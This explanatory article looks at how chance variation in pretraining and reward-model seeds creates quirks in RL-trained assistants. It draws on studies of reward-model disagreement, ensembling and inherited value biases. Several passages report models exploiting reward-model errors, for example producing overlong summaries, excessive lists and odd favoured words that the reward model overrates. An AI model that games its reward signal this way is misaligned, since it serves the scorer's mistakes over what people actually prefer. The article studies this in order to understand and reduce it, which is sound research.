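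The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. At the largest size, they agreed with human choices between assistant answers 69.2% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But they made different mistakes. Given the same 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave the highest score to different ones more than half the time.

RL moved the model in training toward answers that its own reward model scored highly, including some it overrated, and the reward models agreed less about how to rank these new answers. Agreement was lowest between reward models from different pretraining runs, and it fell most when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak.

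The covariance formula from the GPT-4o case shows how an accident in the reward model becomes a habit. Write the reward from a reward model with seed $s$ as $r_s = r^* + b + \delta_s$. Here $r^*$ is what people actually prefer, $b$ is the error that every seed learns from the data, and $\delta_s$ is the error peculiar to this seed. The push toward a habit $g$ is then

$$\text{Cov}(g, r_s) = \text{Cov}(g, r^*) + \text{Cov}(g, b) + \text{Cov}(g, \delta_s)$$

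If the developer repeats RL with the same reward model, the scoring errors stay the same. A habit caused by $\delta_s$ would therefore tend to recur across runs, although another reward model trained on the same data might not have favored it. Such an error may be why OpenAI's Nerdy reward favored goblins.

Eisenstein and colleagues used RL to train models with each of five reward models that differed in pretraining seed. Summaries became much longer under all five, so the preference for length was a shared error. In assistant conversations, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50% under three of the five, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. The strength of the preference for lists therefore seems to have varied with the seed, though chance in the RL runs could also explain the difference.

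Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces the errors specific to each one. In a test on summarization, the candidate summary chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's summary 85.3% of the time. The summary chosen by an average of five won 87.3% of the time if the five shared a pretraining run and 90% if they did not. But models trained with the averaged reward still wrote overlong summaries and too many lists, because averaging does not remove errors that the reward models share.

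Averaging reward models can make a quirk more consistent. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people are indifferent to a habit, but errors shared by the reward models add 0.02 to its reward, and seed-specific errors have a standard deviation of 0.04. A single reward model would then favor the habit 69% of the time, and an average of five would favor it 87% of the time.

A newer test suggests that the seed matters most when a question has several equally good answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained a reward model with five seeds and scored each version on the benchmark from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). One part of the benchmark, called Ties, includes such questions, for example naming a color of the rainbow. A good reward model should prefer every correct answer to every wrong one, without strong preferences among the correct ones. The Ties score varied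 by 0.072 across seeds but by only 0.008 across five runs with the same seed. A favorite word or format is most likely to arise when answers are otherwise equally good, so a reward model's seed could create a quirk by affecting these judgments.

Those figures also show that repeating a seed can work for a short fine-tuning run, even though it failed for a long pretraining run. The assistants in the same study varied less than the reward models. Their average benchmark score had a standard deviation of 0.006 across five seeds, but such an average would not show whether an assistant had a favorite word.

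The reward model and the assistant can also inherit the same chance quirk from pretraining. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter assistant with RL, and performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different starting model than the assistant. Developers therefore have a reason to build both from the same line of models. If both come from one pretraining run, an odd preference from that run could appear in the assistant's answers and in the scores those answers receive, though no study here tested this directly.

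A reward model can keep biases from pretraining even after it is trained on preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma base models on identical data. The Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma versions gave them to words about relationships, such as "love". In one pair of runs, this gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then persisted.

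Training on about 100,000 or more preference pairs largely closed the gap between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, but those built on Qwen still differed from both. The researchers varied the base model's family, which is a pipeline choice, and kept the seed fixed. A difference between two pretraining runs on the same data might be smaller and easier to remove.

### How much applies to large commercial models

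Commercial assistants go through the same kinds of training stages, so they can inherit chance effects in the same ways, but the size of those effects is unknown. In Chang and colleagues' main data recipe, the correlation was higher within a pretraining run than between runs by 0.204 in models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. Three sizes are too few to predict the difference in a model hundreds of times larger.

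Computing time is the main obstacle to finding out. One pretraining rerun of a 1-billion-parameter model took about 745 GPU-hours, while post-training one such model took about 30. The researchers cite another group that pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters, each taking about 15,000 hours on older chips.

Longer post-training could weaken or strengthen chance differences inherited from pretraining or the reward model. More preference data narrowed the gap between Christian and colleagues' reward models, and the final stretch of pretraining had less effect when it was a smaller part of the whole. But identical RL also made a hidden difference between two branches visible, and a longer RL stage might give such differences more time to grow. None of these studies repeated pretraining, reward model training and RL together.

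Releases built on the same base model share the chance effects of its pretraining run, so those effects alone can't explain why one release has a habit that the next one lacks. A newly pretrained base model has different chance effects. Based on the variance shares for the overall refusal failure rate, two models from separate pretraining runs would typically differ in that rate about 1.6 times as much as two models from the same run, even with an identical pipeline. Outsiders can apply this reasoning only if they know which releases share a base model, and developers often don't disclose that.
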